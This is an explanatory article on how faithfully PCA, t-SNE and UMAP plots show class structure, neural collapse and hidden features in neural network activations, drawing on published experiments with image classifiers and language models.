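# Do dimensionality-reduction plots faithfully show structure in neural network representations?

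## How is a plot of a network's activations made, and what would make it faithful?

Dimensionality reduction replaces long lists of numbers with short ones while keeping some chosen property of the originals. If each short list has two numbers, they can serve as coordinates, so data with too many dimensions to picture can be drawn as a scatter plot. Statisticians have made such plots for decades. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) traces the first two-dimensional plot from principal component analysis to a 1960 paper on turtles, which plotted the shell measurements of 48 animals as one dot per animal. Machine-learning researchers now apply the same methods to neural networks. They record the numbers a network computes while producing an answer, project them to two dimensions, and look at the dots for signs of what the network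 has learned.

A network trained to sort photographs into ten categories consists of layers, stages of computation that each take in the numbers from the stage before and output new ones. The last layer outputs ten scores, one per category. The layer before it, the penultimate layer, might output 512 numbers for each image, which are the image's activation, or representation, at that layer. Passing 10,000 images through the network produces a table with 10,000 rows and 512 columns. Each row also has a class label, the category that the dataset assigns to that image. A projection maps each row to two coordinates, reducing about five million numbers to 20,000. The plot shows each image as a dot at its coordinates, coloured by its label.

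People usually want one of two things from the plot. Some want to know whether the network tells the classes apart. Researchers can test this with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations to predict some property of the input. If the probe predicts well on images it was not trained on, the activations contain that information, whatever the plot looks like. Others are looking for data poisoning, which means corrupting part of the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger pattern. For instance, a small yellow square might make the classifier output "truck" for any photograph. They hope that poisoned images will stand out among the dots.

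Whether either hope is reasonable depends on how the 512 numbers became two, and three methods account for most of the plots in question.

### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes its coordinates from the directions in which the activations vary most. Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the activations, with $n = 10{,}000$. The first step is centring: subtract the mean activation $\bar{x}$ from every row, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. The second is to compute the covariance matrix

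$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top .$$

This is a 512 × 512 table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each of the 512 numbers, and the other entries record how each pair of them varies together. The third step finds the eigenvectors of $S$, the directions $v_j$ for which $S v_j = \lambda_j v_j$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the activations along $v_j$. Sort the directions from largest eigenvalue to smallest, keep the first two, and the dot for image $i$ goes at

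$$\big(v_1^\top (x_i - \bar{x}),\; v_2^\top (x_i - \bar{x})\big).$$

As de Bodt and colleagues put it, no other linear map to two dimensions keeps more of the variance, and none reconstructs the original points with less error. How much it keeps is a separate matter, and PCA at least comes with a number for it, the share of variance explained:

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{512}} .$$

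The share of variance in the first two components varies widely between kinds of data. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a biology paper, calls more than 95% "not unusual". The shares in de Bodt and colleagues' examples are much lower. For 23,800 mouse brain cells, after preprocessing, the first two components held 49.1% of the variance. For 485,900 paragraphs of Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers, they held 6.6%. The paragraphs are the closest of these examples to a classifier's activations, since a neural network produced the vectors. If the variance were spread evenly over 768 directions, two of them would hold 0.26%, so the 6.6% does reflect real structure, but a plot of those two components leaves out the other 93.4% of the variance.

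PCA chooses directions only by their variance, whether that variance comes from lighting, image size or class, and $S$ is computed without the labels. An orthogonal projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two activations are at least as far apart as their dots in a PCA plot. Activations whose dots overlap can be any distance apart, because they may differ along components the plot leaves out.

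### t-SNE

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, gave up on preserving large distances. Their method, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, first turns the distances between activations into probabilities of being neighbours. For image $i$, imagine a lottery among the other 9,999 images in which the odds fall off with distance along a Gaussian bell curve centred on $x_i$:

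$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

The bandwidth $\sigma_i$, the width of the bell, differs from point to point. The user chooses a perplexity, defined as $2^{H(P_i)}$, where $H(P_i)$ is the entropy of image $i$'s lottery in bits, and the program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that produces it. A lottery with equal odds on exactly 30 images has a perplexity of 30, so perplexity is a soft count of neighbours; van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical. A point in a crowded region gets a narrow bell and a point in an empty region gets a wide one, so at a perplexity of 30 both have roughly 30 neighbours. This step discards most of the information about how dense each region was, before anything is drawn. The program then averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, which also ensures that an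 isolated point still affects the layout.

The second ingredient is a matching set of probabilities for the dots $y_i$ in the plane, from a Student-t curve instead of a Gaussian:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}} .$$

The switch to the Student-t curve addresses what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but only three can in a plane. Doubling the radius around a point also multiplies the available space by 1,024 in ten dimensions and by only four in the plane, so the plane has too little room for all the points at a moderate distance. The Student-t curve has a much heavier tail than the Gaussian, so dots can be far apart and still have a moderate $q_{ij}$. This lets moderately distant points move outwards, which opens gaps between groups.

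Finally the program scatters the dots in a tiny random blob and moves them step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

The objective mostly rewards keeping neighbours together. If two close neighbours are drawn so far apart that $p$ is a hundred times $q$, the pair adds $p \log 100$ to the total. Swapping the two values gives a distant pair drawn too close together, whose term is negative and a hundred times smaller in magnitude. This second error raises the total only indirectly, because the $q$ values must sum to one and probability assigned to a false pair is missing elsewhere. The Student-t version pushes dissimilar points apart fairly strongly when they land close to each other, more than the older Gaussian version did, but it does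 not require the distance between two far-apart groups to be right.

t-SNE's objective has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different plots. In their main experiments, van der Maaten and Hinton used PCA to reduce the data to 30 dimensions before running t-SNE, to save time and suppress noise. A plot made this way combines two projections, and t-SNE can't recover information that PCA discarded.

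### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) from topology and category theory, but the algorithm they describe is simpler than the theory. It builds a weighted graph and then lays it out in the plane.

To build the graph, the program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each activation, with $k$ chosen by the user. Let $\rho_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to its very nearest neighbour. The link from $x_i$ to a neighbour $x_j$ gets the weight

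$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{-\max(0,\, d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where the program picks $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights sum to $\log_2 k$. With $k = 15$ that is about 3.9 for every point, whether its neighbours are near or far. The nearest neighbour always gets weight 1, even if it is a long way off. The links run in both directions and may disagree, so the program merges weights $a$ and $b$ into $a + b - ab$. All other pairs get zero. For 10,000 images this leaves at most 150,000 links out of about 50 million pairs, and the layout never uses the distances between the rest.

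The layout works like a system of springs. Linked dots attract each other in proportion to the weight of the link, and each dot is also pushed away from a random sample of the others. These forces come from a cross-entropy between the link weights $w_{ij}$ and a closeness score $\nu_{ij}$ in the plane, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two dots move apart:

$$\sum_{i,j} \left[ w_{ij} \log \frac{w_{ij}}{\nu_{ij}} + (1 - w_{ij}) \log \frac{1 - w_{ij}}{1 - \nu_{ij}} \right].$$

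The first term penalises linked points that sit far apart in the plot, and the second penalises unlinked points that sit close together. A further setting, min-dist, controls how tightly dots may pack, so some of the compactness of a clump in a UMAP plot is the user's choice. McInnes and colleagues call this setting "an essentially aesthetic parameter". Much of the rest of the compactness comes from the method itself. According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP differs from t-SNE mainly in its stronger attraction, which gives tighter and more pronounced clusters, while differences such as how the two methods weight their links matter little.

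All three methods also depend on the definition of distance. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, but there are others, such as Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a distribution in units of that distribution's spread.

### Faithful to what?

Reducing activations from 512 dimensions to two always loses something unless they already lie on a flat plane, so a plot's faithfulness has to be judged one property at a time. A plot is faithful to a property if a reader can read that property correctly from the dots. At least five properties matter for activations, and a plot can show one well and another badly.

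A plot is faithful to distances if pairs of points that are twice as far apart in the activations are about twice as far apart on the page. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (Ros, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) describes the usual scores. Stress adds up the squared differences between original and plotted distances, and Shepard goodness is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

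One measure of faithfulness uses only each point's nearest neighbours. *Classes are not Clusters* (Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions, which compare two lists: the point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the activations and its $k$ nearest neighbours in the plot. False neighbours are only on the plot's list, and missed neighbours are only on the activations' list. If $k$ is 10 and the lists share four points, there are six false neighbours and six missed ones. The two counts always match because the lists are the same length, which is why the common scores, trustworthiness and continuity, also use how far each false or missed neighbour ranks outside the other list.

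A cluster is a dense group of points with emptier space around it. A plot can split one cluster into several or fuse several into one. Jeon and colleagues point out that neighbour scores can fail to detect changes to clusters, because a plot can squeeze a loose group into a tight clump without changing any point's nearest neighbours.

A plot shows *class separation* faithfully if labeled classes that overlap in the plot also overlap in the 512-dimensional activations, and classes with clear space between them in the plot are also clearly separated in the activations.

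*Outliers.* In a faithful plot, a dot sits far from all the others exactly when its activation does. This matters a lot to someone looking for a few bad training images. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that t-SNE's output cannot always show how extreme an outlier is.

Which projection is most faithful depends on which of these properties is measured. De Bodt and colleagues ran six methods on four datasets and scored each plot twice, once by the fraction of each point's 10 nearest neighbours that the plot preserved and once by the correlation between original and plotted distances. t-SNE scored best on neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which fits the distances directly, scored best on distances.

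A plot can score well and still be misleading. Ros and colleagues scattered 2,000 points at random on a flat plane in three-dimensional space. This is about as easy as the task gets, and PCA reproduced the plane perfectly. t-SNE at perplexity 30 broke it into patterns that don't exist in the data. Yet the stress and trustworthiness scores were nearly the same for both plots, because each point had moved only slightly relative to its neighbours. t-SNE had changed the empty space between the points, which people use to pick out groups.

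### Classes, clusters and colours

People most often judge a plot of activations by whether each colour forms its own clump. This conflates classes with clusters, which need not coincide, because a class is a label someone attached to the inputs and a cluster is a group of points that lie close together.

One class can occupy several clusters. In van der Maaten and Hinton's map of 6,000 handwritten digits, the "continental" sevens form a small cluster apart from the other sevens. In their plot of face photographs, the ten pictures of one person sometimes fall into two groups, usually because in some of them the person faces another way or wears glasses. These plots were made from pixels, but the same point applies to activations. The split probably shows correctly that the method's distances separate those images, and calling it an error assumes that the labels are the only structure that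 matters.

Several classes can also share a cluster. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) examines the neighbour weights of a dataset with six labels before projecting it. For class 5, 97% of the weight came from its own class. Classes 3 and 4 were mixed with each other, as were classes 0, 1 and 2. The projection showed much the same structure, with class 5 fairly well separated and the others mixed. The plot reflected the neighbour weights, though someone expecting six clusters would call it a failure.

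Jeon and colleagues conclude from this that ranking projections by how cleanly the colours separate is misleading when the classes overlap in the data. It favours a plot that artificially pulls the classes apart over one that shows the overlap. They propose measuring how well the labels match clusters in both the original space and the plot, and counting a difference in either direction as distortion. That seems right, and it means that a plot of activations without class clusters is not by itself evidence that the projection went wrong, since the layer may not separate the classes.

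What does give colour some evidential value is that it comes last. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP in their standard forms are unsupervised: they receive the activations and never see the labels. van der Maaten and Hinton say so of their own figures, where the class only selected the colour or symbol of each dot. Shuffle the labels and the colours scramble, but no dot moves. If the colours nevertheless line up with the clumps, the projection cannot have arranged this to please anyone. (Supervised projections do use labels, and UMAP has supervised and semi-supervised versions, which Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021), in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*, cover in their survey. A caption ought to mention it if a plot comes from one of these.)

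The projection had no access to the labels, but the network was trained to predict them. Tidy colours on the training images may therefore reflect memorised answers, and images held back from training make a better test. The order in which points are drawn can also mislead. De Bodt and colleagues warn that small groups disappear underneath large ones, so 50 poisoned images among 10,000 could be invisible just because the program drew them first. Labels can also affect the layout through the choice of settings. In one scenario of *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, the class labels guide the choice of perplexity. Anyone who tries five perplexities and publishes the plot with the neatest colours has done the same thing informally, and the published plot doesn't show that the other four were tried.

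## When does a plot correctly reveal the classes a network has learned?

A two-dimensional plot is most likely to show a network's classes correctly when there are few classes, the activations come from a late layer, and differences between classes make up most of the variance. Long training tends to produce the third condition in a classifier. Images of the same class end up with nearly the same activation, and the classes end up at equal distances from one another.

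### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this end state neural collapse. They trained 480 image classifiers, across seven datasets and three types of network, well past the point where the networks got almost every training image right. In the penultimate layer, the variation within each class shrank towards zero, so the representation of every dog image, for example, ended up close to the dog average. Measured from the overall mean, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles, which puts them at the corners of a simplex (an equilateral triangle for three classes, a regular tetrahedron for four, and the higher-dimensional equivalent for more). By the end, the networks' decisions nearly matched those made by simply picking the class with the nearest mean.

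Both changes make classes easier to see in a scatter plot. Tight classes form compact clumps, and if nothing varies within any class, all the variance PCA finds is between classes.

Real networks only approach this state. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as gradual, with signs appearing before the training error reaches zero. Collapse is also mainly a finding about training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that it did not carry over to test images for a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This is disputed, and *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites another group that did find collapse on test images. Plots of held-out images may therefore show looser clumps than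 the theory describes.

### How much of it fits on two axes

Suppose the collapse is complete and all $K$ classes have the same number of images. Write $m_c$ for the mean of class $c$ minus the overall mean, and $r$ for the length that all the $m_c$ share. These vectors sum to zero, which fixes the angle $\theta$ between any two of them:

$$0 = \Big\| \sum_{c} m_c \Big\|^2 = K r^2 + K(K-1)\, r^2 \cos\theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

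Now put the $m_c$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $M$. The table of their inner products has $r^2$ on the diagonal and $-r^2/(K-1)$ everywhere else, which is the same as

$$M^\top M = \frac{K r^2}{K-1}\left(I - \frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right).$$

The bracket subtracts the average from a list of $K$ numbers. It leaves $K-1$ independent directions unchanged and sends the remaining one to zero, so $M^\top M$ has $K-1$ equal eigenvalues and one that is zero. The between-class covariance, $\frac{1}{K} M M^\top$, has the same non-zero eigenvalues divided by $K$:

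$$\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = \dots = \lambda_{K-1} = \frac{r^2}{K-1}.$$

The variance is therefore spread evenly over $K-1$ directions, and a two-dimensional plot keeps $2/(K-1)$ of it. Squared distances between class means shrink by the same factor on average, so the distances shrink by roughly the square root of that factor.

| Classes | Variance kept by two axes | Typical plotted distance between class means, as a share of the true one |
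|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 22% | 47% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 4.5% |

With three classes the plot is exact, an equilateral triangle with one clump at each corner. (The picture that Papyan and colleagues use to illustrate collapse shows three randomly chosen classes out of CIFAR-10's ten.)

With ten classes, a PCA plot of a fully collapsed network loses 78% of the variance, but the ten tight clumps will usually still land in different places on the page. Their relative positions mean very little, though. All nine eigenvalues are equal, so small leftover irregularities determine which pair of directions PCA picks. If "cat" lands next to "dog", that is almost entirely chance, because in the activations every class is equally far from every other. With 1,000 classes, the plot keeps only 0.2% of the variance, and neighbouring clumps will overlap unless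 each is extremely tight.

### Which layers a PCA plot works for

Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, measured how many principal components it takes to tell the classes apart at each depth of a network. They used a ResNet-18 that classified 92.5% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. At the output of each of its eight blocks of layers, they standardised the activations, ran PCA on the training images, kept the first $d$ components, and trained three simple classifiers on those coordinates alone. The first took a vote among the 10 nearest training images, the second picked the nearest class mean, and the third was a support vector machine, which fits flat boundaries with the widest possible margin between classes. They scored all three on test images, for values of $d$ from 1 up to the full size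 of the layer.

At $d = 2$ these classifiers use the same two coordinates that a PCA plot would show, so their accuracy is a fair measure of how much class information the plot contains.

In blocks 6 to 8, all three classifiers needed only two or three components to reach 90% of their best accuracy there. From block 5 onwards, accuracy rose to the network's own level within one to ten components and then stayed flat. The components needed to reach 90% held only 20% to 40% of the variance in this half of the network. This roughly matches collapse, under which two components would hold 22% of the variance and three would hold 33% when there are ten classes. Harley and colleagues also read the result as collapse, and place its onset between blocks 4 and 5.

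In the earlier blocks, by contrast, the nearest-neighbour classifier improved up to about 100 components and then got worse, the nearest-mean classifier levelled off at about the same point, and the support vector machine kept improving with more components. Some of the class information in these blocks is therefore in low-variance directions, which a plot of the top two components can't show.

For this network, a PCA plot would show most of the class structure in the last three blocks but miss a lot of it in the first four. This is one network on one ten-class dataset, and the 90% threshold is lenient. Ninety per cent of 92.5% is about 83%, so even in the last three blocks, roughly one test image in six could be plotted among images of another class, and some blocks need a third axis to do that well.

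### Early plots of hidden layers

In 2016, before anyone had described neural collapse, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used plots to compare layers in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*. They ran t-SNE on the hidden layers of two kinds of network, a plain one with four hidden layers of 1,000 units each and a convolutional one, the type usually used for images. They plotted 2,000 test images at a time and scored each plot by its neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a dot's six nearest neighbours that belong to the same class as the dot, averaged over all dots.

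On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, the plain network's last hidden layer scored 21% before training. After training, its first hidden layer scored 53% and its last scored 67%. The convolutional network was the better classifier (94% accuracy against 77%), and its last hidden layer scored 85%. The same layer scored 94% on training images, which is consistent with the concern that training images make the classes look more clearly separated than they are.

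On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, their plot of the trained network scored 98%. But a plot of the raw pixels scored 89%, and a plot of the last hidden layer of an untrained network, with random weights, scored 84%. Most of the separation in the trained network's plot was therefore there before training and shouldn't be credited to it. A plot of the untrained network takes minutes to make and would show this, so it seems a pity that so few published plots come with one.

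Rauber and colleagues also noticed, unexpectedly, that each digit formed two clumps in the SVHN plots instead of one. They looked at the images and found dark digits on light backgrounds in one clump and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. If this difference caused the split, removing it from the images should merge the clumps and might help the classifier. They replaced each photograph with a map of its edges, which looks much the same whichever side is darker, and retrained the networks. The double clumps disappeared. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the plain network, or 1,030 more test images classified correctly, and by 0.65 points for the convolutional one.

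The disappearance of the double clumps is good evidence that contrast caused the split. The accuracy gain is weaker evidence because edge maps also change other things about an image. Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that other preprocessing was already known to help sometimes on this dataset. They also looked for the split only in further t-SNE plots and did not measure it in the activations.

They concluded that clear separation between classes in such a plot "surely implies an easy classification task", but that unclear separation need not imply a hard one. In their CIFAR-10 plot, for example, the neighbourhood hit was just 53%, although the network classified 79% of the same images correctly. Experiments by Yang and colleagues show that clear separation implies an easy task only under a certain condition.

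### Classes that were not in the training labels

Yang and colleagues tested whether collapse erases everything about an image except its label. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs (airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, deer with truck), so that airplanes and dogs, for example, had the same label. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it had collapsed onto them.

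A PCA plot of the penultimate layer showed five clumps, as the theory predicts. When t-SNE was run on each merged class separately, each one split into two clumps that matched the original classes. The two results are compatible because differences between merged classes account for most of the variance, so PCA's axes mainly capture those differences. t-SNE sets its bandwidth from each point's own neighbourhood, so when it is run on a single merged class, it magnifies the small variation that remains.

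A method that magnifies small variation could also magnify noise, so the plot alone is not enough to show that the network distinguishes the original classes. Yang and colleagues therefore ran two checks without the plot. They computed the average squared distance between every pair of original classes from the complete activations, and found that two dogs were on average closer together than a dog and an airplane. This difference remained long after the training error reached zero, including after 1,000 passes through the training data. They also trained a linear probe on the activations with the original ten labels, and it did about as well on test images as a network trained on all ten classes from the start.

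The paper's headline result comes from a third test, which does rely on t-SNE. Running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the t-SNE coordinates split each merged class in two. The resulting ten clusters were used as labels to train a linear probe on the full activations, and the probe matched the true classes of over 93% of the test images. Although the clusters came from a plot, the true test labels did not, so they provide an independent check. If t-SNE had split each pair arbitrarily, the probe would have found the right pair and then guessed between its two members, scoring around 50%.

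The result held for ResNet and DenseNet architectures, but a VGG network, an older design, collapsed onto the merged labels with no visible trace of the original classes. Yang and colleagues don't know why. Some training settings also preserved the finer structure better than others. The similarity of the merged classes matters too. CIFAR-100, a related dataset, has 100 classes officially sorted into 20 groups of similar classes. In a network trained on those groups, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together, as did crabs and lobsters, while buses and trains separated from the bicycles. When Yang and colleagues grouped the 100 classes at random, the classes within each group separated much more clearly.

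They also ran the experiment in reverse, randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 class in two and training on the resulting 20 labels. No feature of the images distinguishes the two halves of a class, so the network could only memorise which label each image had. The activations formed ten groups early in training, matching the original classes, but later collapsed towards 20, one for each new label. A faithful plot of the training images at that later stage would show clear separation between classes that no one could tell apart in new images. Rauber and colleagues' rule that clear separation implies an easy task can therefore be trusted only for held-out images.

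### Language models

The merged-label result is convincing because distances and probes in the full activation space agree with the plot. Some recent work on language models also starts with a PCA plot and then uses other methods to test what it seems to show.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer the same 240 questions while playing 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They averaged the activations for each character and ran PCA on the averages. The first component had fantastical characters at one end and roles like reviewer and consultant at the other, and the models' default assistant persona was almost at the reviewer and consultant extreme. To test this reading, they computed a direction without PCA, by subtracting the average over all characters from the default persona's average activation. This direction was similar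 to the first component (cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model). They then added multiples of it to the activations as the models wrote. Pushing away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities, so the direction affects behaviour.

Averaging helped make conditions favourable here by removing most of the variation within each character, so that the differences between characters dominated. In ordinary chat responses, which were not averaged across questions, the components of this persona space explained only 19% to 34% of the variance. Lu and colleagues also warn that the first component may not match the assistant direction in every model. To find a direction that separates two languages, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) keeps 150 components, measures how well each one separates the languages, and intervenes on the best one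 rather than relying on the first.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, gave two language models multiple-choice questions and recorded the activations at each answer option. In PCA plots of these activations, correct and incorrect options separated, most clearly in the middle layers. But the questions were trivial ("This object is white. What color is this object?"), so the plots might only have shown whether a word had already appeared in the question. When they repeated the experiment with 200 randomly chosen school science questions, where word repetition is a much less useful clue to the answer, the PCA plots showed only hints of separation in some layers.

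Linear probes gave clearer evidence. Wong and colleagues trained them on the science questions to identify the option the model would choose, then applied them without retraining to the colour questions. From the middle layers onwards, the probes ranked the model's choice first every time. The separation in the original plots was therefore real and not just an effect of repeated words.

In the intervention, Wong and colleagues ran a model on an altered question in which the correct answer had moved to a different position, and replaced only the activation's coordinate along the probe's direction with its value from the original run. They measured how far the original answer's score recovered, with 0 for no recovery and 1 for full recovery. When they matched options between the two runs by letter, recovery was 0.75 to 0.87 in one model and 0.38 to 0.45 in the other. When they matched options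 by text, it was about zero or negative. The direction therefore influences the answer, but it seems tied to the option's letter as well as its correctness, which nobody could have seen from the plot.

The probes stayed accurate through the final layers, while the PCA plots showed the clearest separation in the middle layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that late layers reorganise the information so that correctness no longer dominates the variance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports a similar pattern after disturbing the activations at one of ten positions in a prompt and plotting the three leading components of the averaged results. In all three models, ten separate clusters appeared at a layer that a k-means analysis had already identified. By the last layer, the clusters in one model had partly mixed again. The advice to plot a late layer comes from image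 classifiers, where training pushes the final layers towards collapse. In a language model, the clearest plot may come from a middle layer.

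## How can PCA hide structure that is present?

A PCA plot shows the two directions along which the activations vary most. This is useful for seeing the largest differences in the data, such as those between classes in a collapsed classifier, although even there two axes keep only $2/(K-1)$ of the variance for $K$ classes. PCA is much less suited to showing what the network uses, because a network can rely heavily on a direction along which its activations hardly vary.

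A direction with little variance can still strongly affect the next layer of the network, because large weights can make up for small activations. The next layer computes a score as $w^\top x$, multiplying each number in the activation by a weight and adding up the results. If the activations along one direction become ten times smaller and the weights along it become ten times larger, every score stays the same. But the variance along that direction falls by a factor of 100, which could move the direction from the first principal component to the last. PCA can't correct for the weights because it takes only the activations as input.

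### An example with three directions

Suppose the activations vary along just three directions. Two of them have nothing to do with class: brightness, say, with a standard deviation of 10, and sharpness, with a standard deviation of 8. The third separates two equally large classes, one centred at +1 and the other at −1, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance along this third direction is 1 from the gap between the classes plus 0.04 from the spread within them. The first two components are therefore brightness and sharpness, and their share of the variance is

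$$\frac{10^2 + 8^2}{10^2 + 8^2 + 1.04} = \frac{164}{165.04} \approx 99.4\%.$$

The plot is a single oval cloud in which the two colours mix completely. All of the class information is in the 0.6% of variance that the plot leaves out. A threshold at zero on the third direction separates the classes almost perfectly. Each class centre is five standard deviations from the threshold, so a point lands on the wrong side about once in 3.5 million. A reader who saw only the plot would probably conclude that this layer doesn't separate the classes, and the caption "99.4% of variance explained" would seem to support that conclusion.

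The class direction would replace sharpness in the plot only if its variance exceeded 64, which would require class centres at about ±8, or 40 standard deviations from the threshold. Accuracy depends on the gap between the classes divided by the spread within them. PCA ranks directions by total variance, which increases with both, so it can rank a direction with a large spread and no class information above one that separates the classes well.

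### Good for classes, bad for anomalies

A real classifier can have the opposite arrangement, with the class information in the top principal components, and still lose something important in the plot. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) ran PCA on the 512-dimensional penultimate layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, then trained a linear probe on different subsets of the components. Accuracy was 94.1% with all 512 components, 94.1% with only the first nine, and 20.5% with components 10 to 512, where guessing would give 10%. Neural collapse also predicts nine directions for ten classes.

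So the other 503 components look like leftovers. Kamoi and Kobayashi next tested them on a different task, which was to notice inputs that don't belong. They fed the network house-number photos from SVHN, which are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that was not in the training data. They scored each input by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the ordinary images, which splits neatly into one term per component:

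$$\Delta^2 = \sum_{i} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the input's coordinate on component $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the ordinary images along it. Dividing by $\lambda_i$ puts all components on the same footing. A deviation of 0.1 is nothing on a component with a standard deviation of 10, but on one with a standard deviation of 0.01 it adds 100 to the total.

Kamoi and Kobayashi measured success by AUROC, the probability (here in per cent) that a randomly chosen image of a house number gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing gives 50. They got 93.92 using all the components and 93.94 using only components 10 to 512, which were nearly useless for classification. The ordinary images barely vary along these components, so even a small departure stands out.

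They found the same pattern in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool the classifier. Both the adversarial examples and the house numbers had a larger spread than ordinary images, even along components with very little variance.

The leading components do detect some anomalies. In a version of the test that measured distances from the nearest class mean, the first nine components scored 88.09 and the rest scored 94.05. This version subtracts the class means before PCA, so its first nine components are not the nine that classified so well. A PCA plot shows only two components, both from the leading end, which scored lower. The component-by-component test covers one network and one kind of foreign image, but the reason for its result is general. In the three-direction example, a point at 5 on the third direction is 20 standard deviations from the nearest class centre,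 yet it can appear in the exact middle of the plotted cloud.

PCA can also miss a group because it is small. If a fraction $p$ of the points lies at distance $D$ from the rest, the gap between the groups contributes $p(1-p)D^2$ to the variance. A group that makes up half of the data contributes $0.25\,D^2$, whereas 50 images among 10,000 contribute about $0.005\,D^2$, fifty times less. The direction that separates a few poisoned images from the rest could therefore easily be a minor component.

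### Simple features take up more room

The example with brightness and sharpness assumed that the useful direction is narrow. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that training can make a useful direction narrow even when a network needs two pieces of information equally. They trained a small network to report two independent facts about lists of 32 ones and zeros. The easy fact was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries added up to an odd number. By the end of training, the network got both right every time on new lists.

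In the penultimate layer, however, the first two principal components formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and showed almost no trace of the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one dropped to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. Someone who saw only the plot might think that the network had learned just the easy feature. As the researchers added more easy features to the task, the hard one moved to lower-ranked components. t-SNE showed the hard feature somewhat better when there was just one easy feature, but it also failed when there were enough of them.

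They also checked that the network used these directions. Adding or subtracting a multiple of the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answer about the hard feature without changing its answer about the easy one. Flipping the answer took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one, as expected if the output weights compensate for the hard feature's small variance.

The gap arises partly because the network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the variance devoted to it kept growing long afterwards, while the network was still learning the hard one. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap also arises because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, using different intermediate steps, which scatters the feature's variance over more directions. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues taught the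 hard feature first and also counted every pattern in the four relevant entries.

How common a feature is also affects how much variance it takes up. Features present in 10% of the training data took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, partly because of the $p(1-p)$ factor above. Simpler features didn't always take up more variance. In one set of image experiments, colour, the easiest feature, took up the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape, the hardest, took up the most in ResNets. The hard feature also took up slightly more variance than the easy one in small networks trained with the Adam algorithm and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The top components of a given network therefore don't necessarily hold its simplest features.

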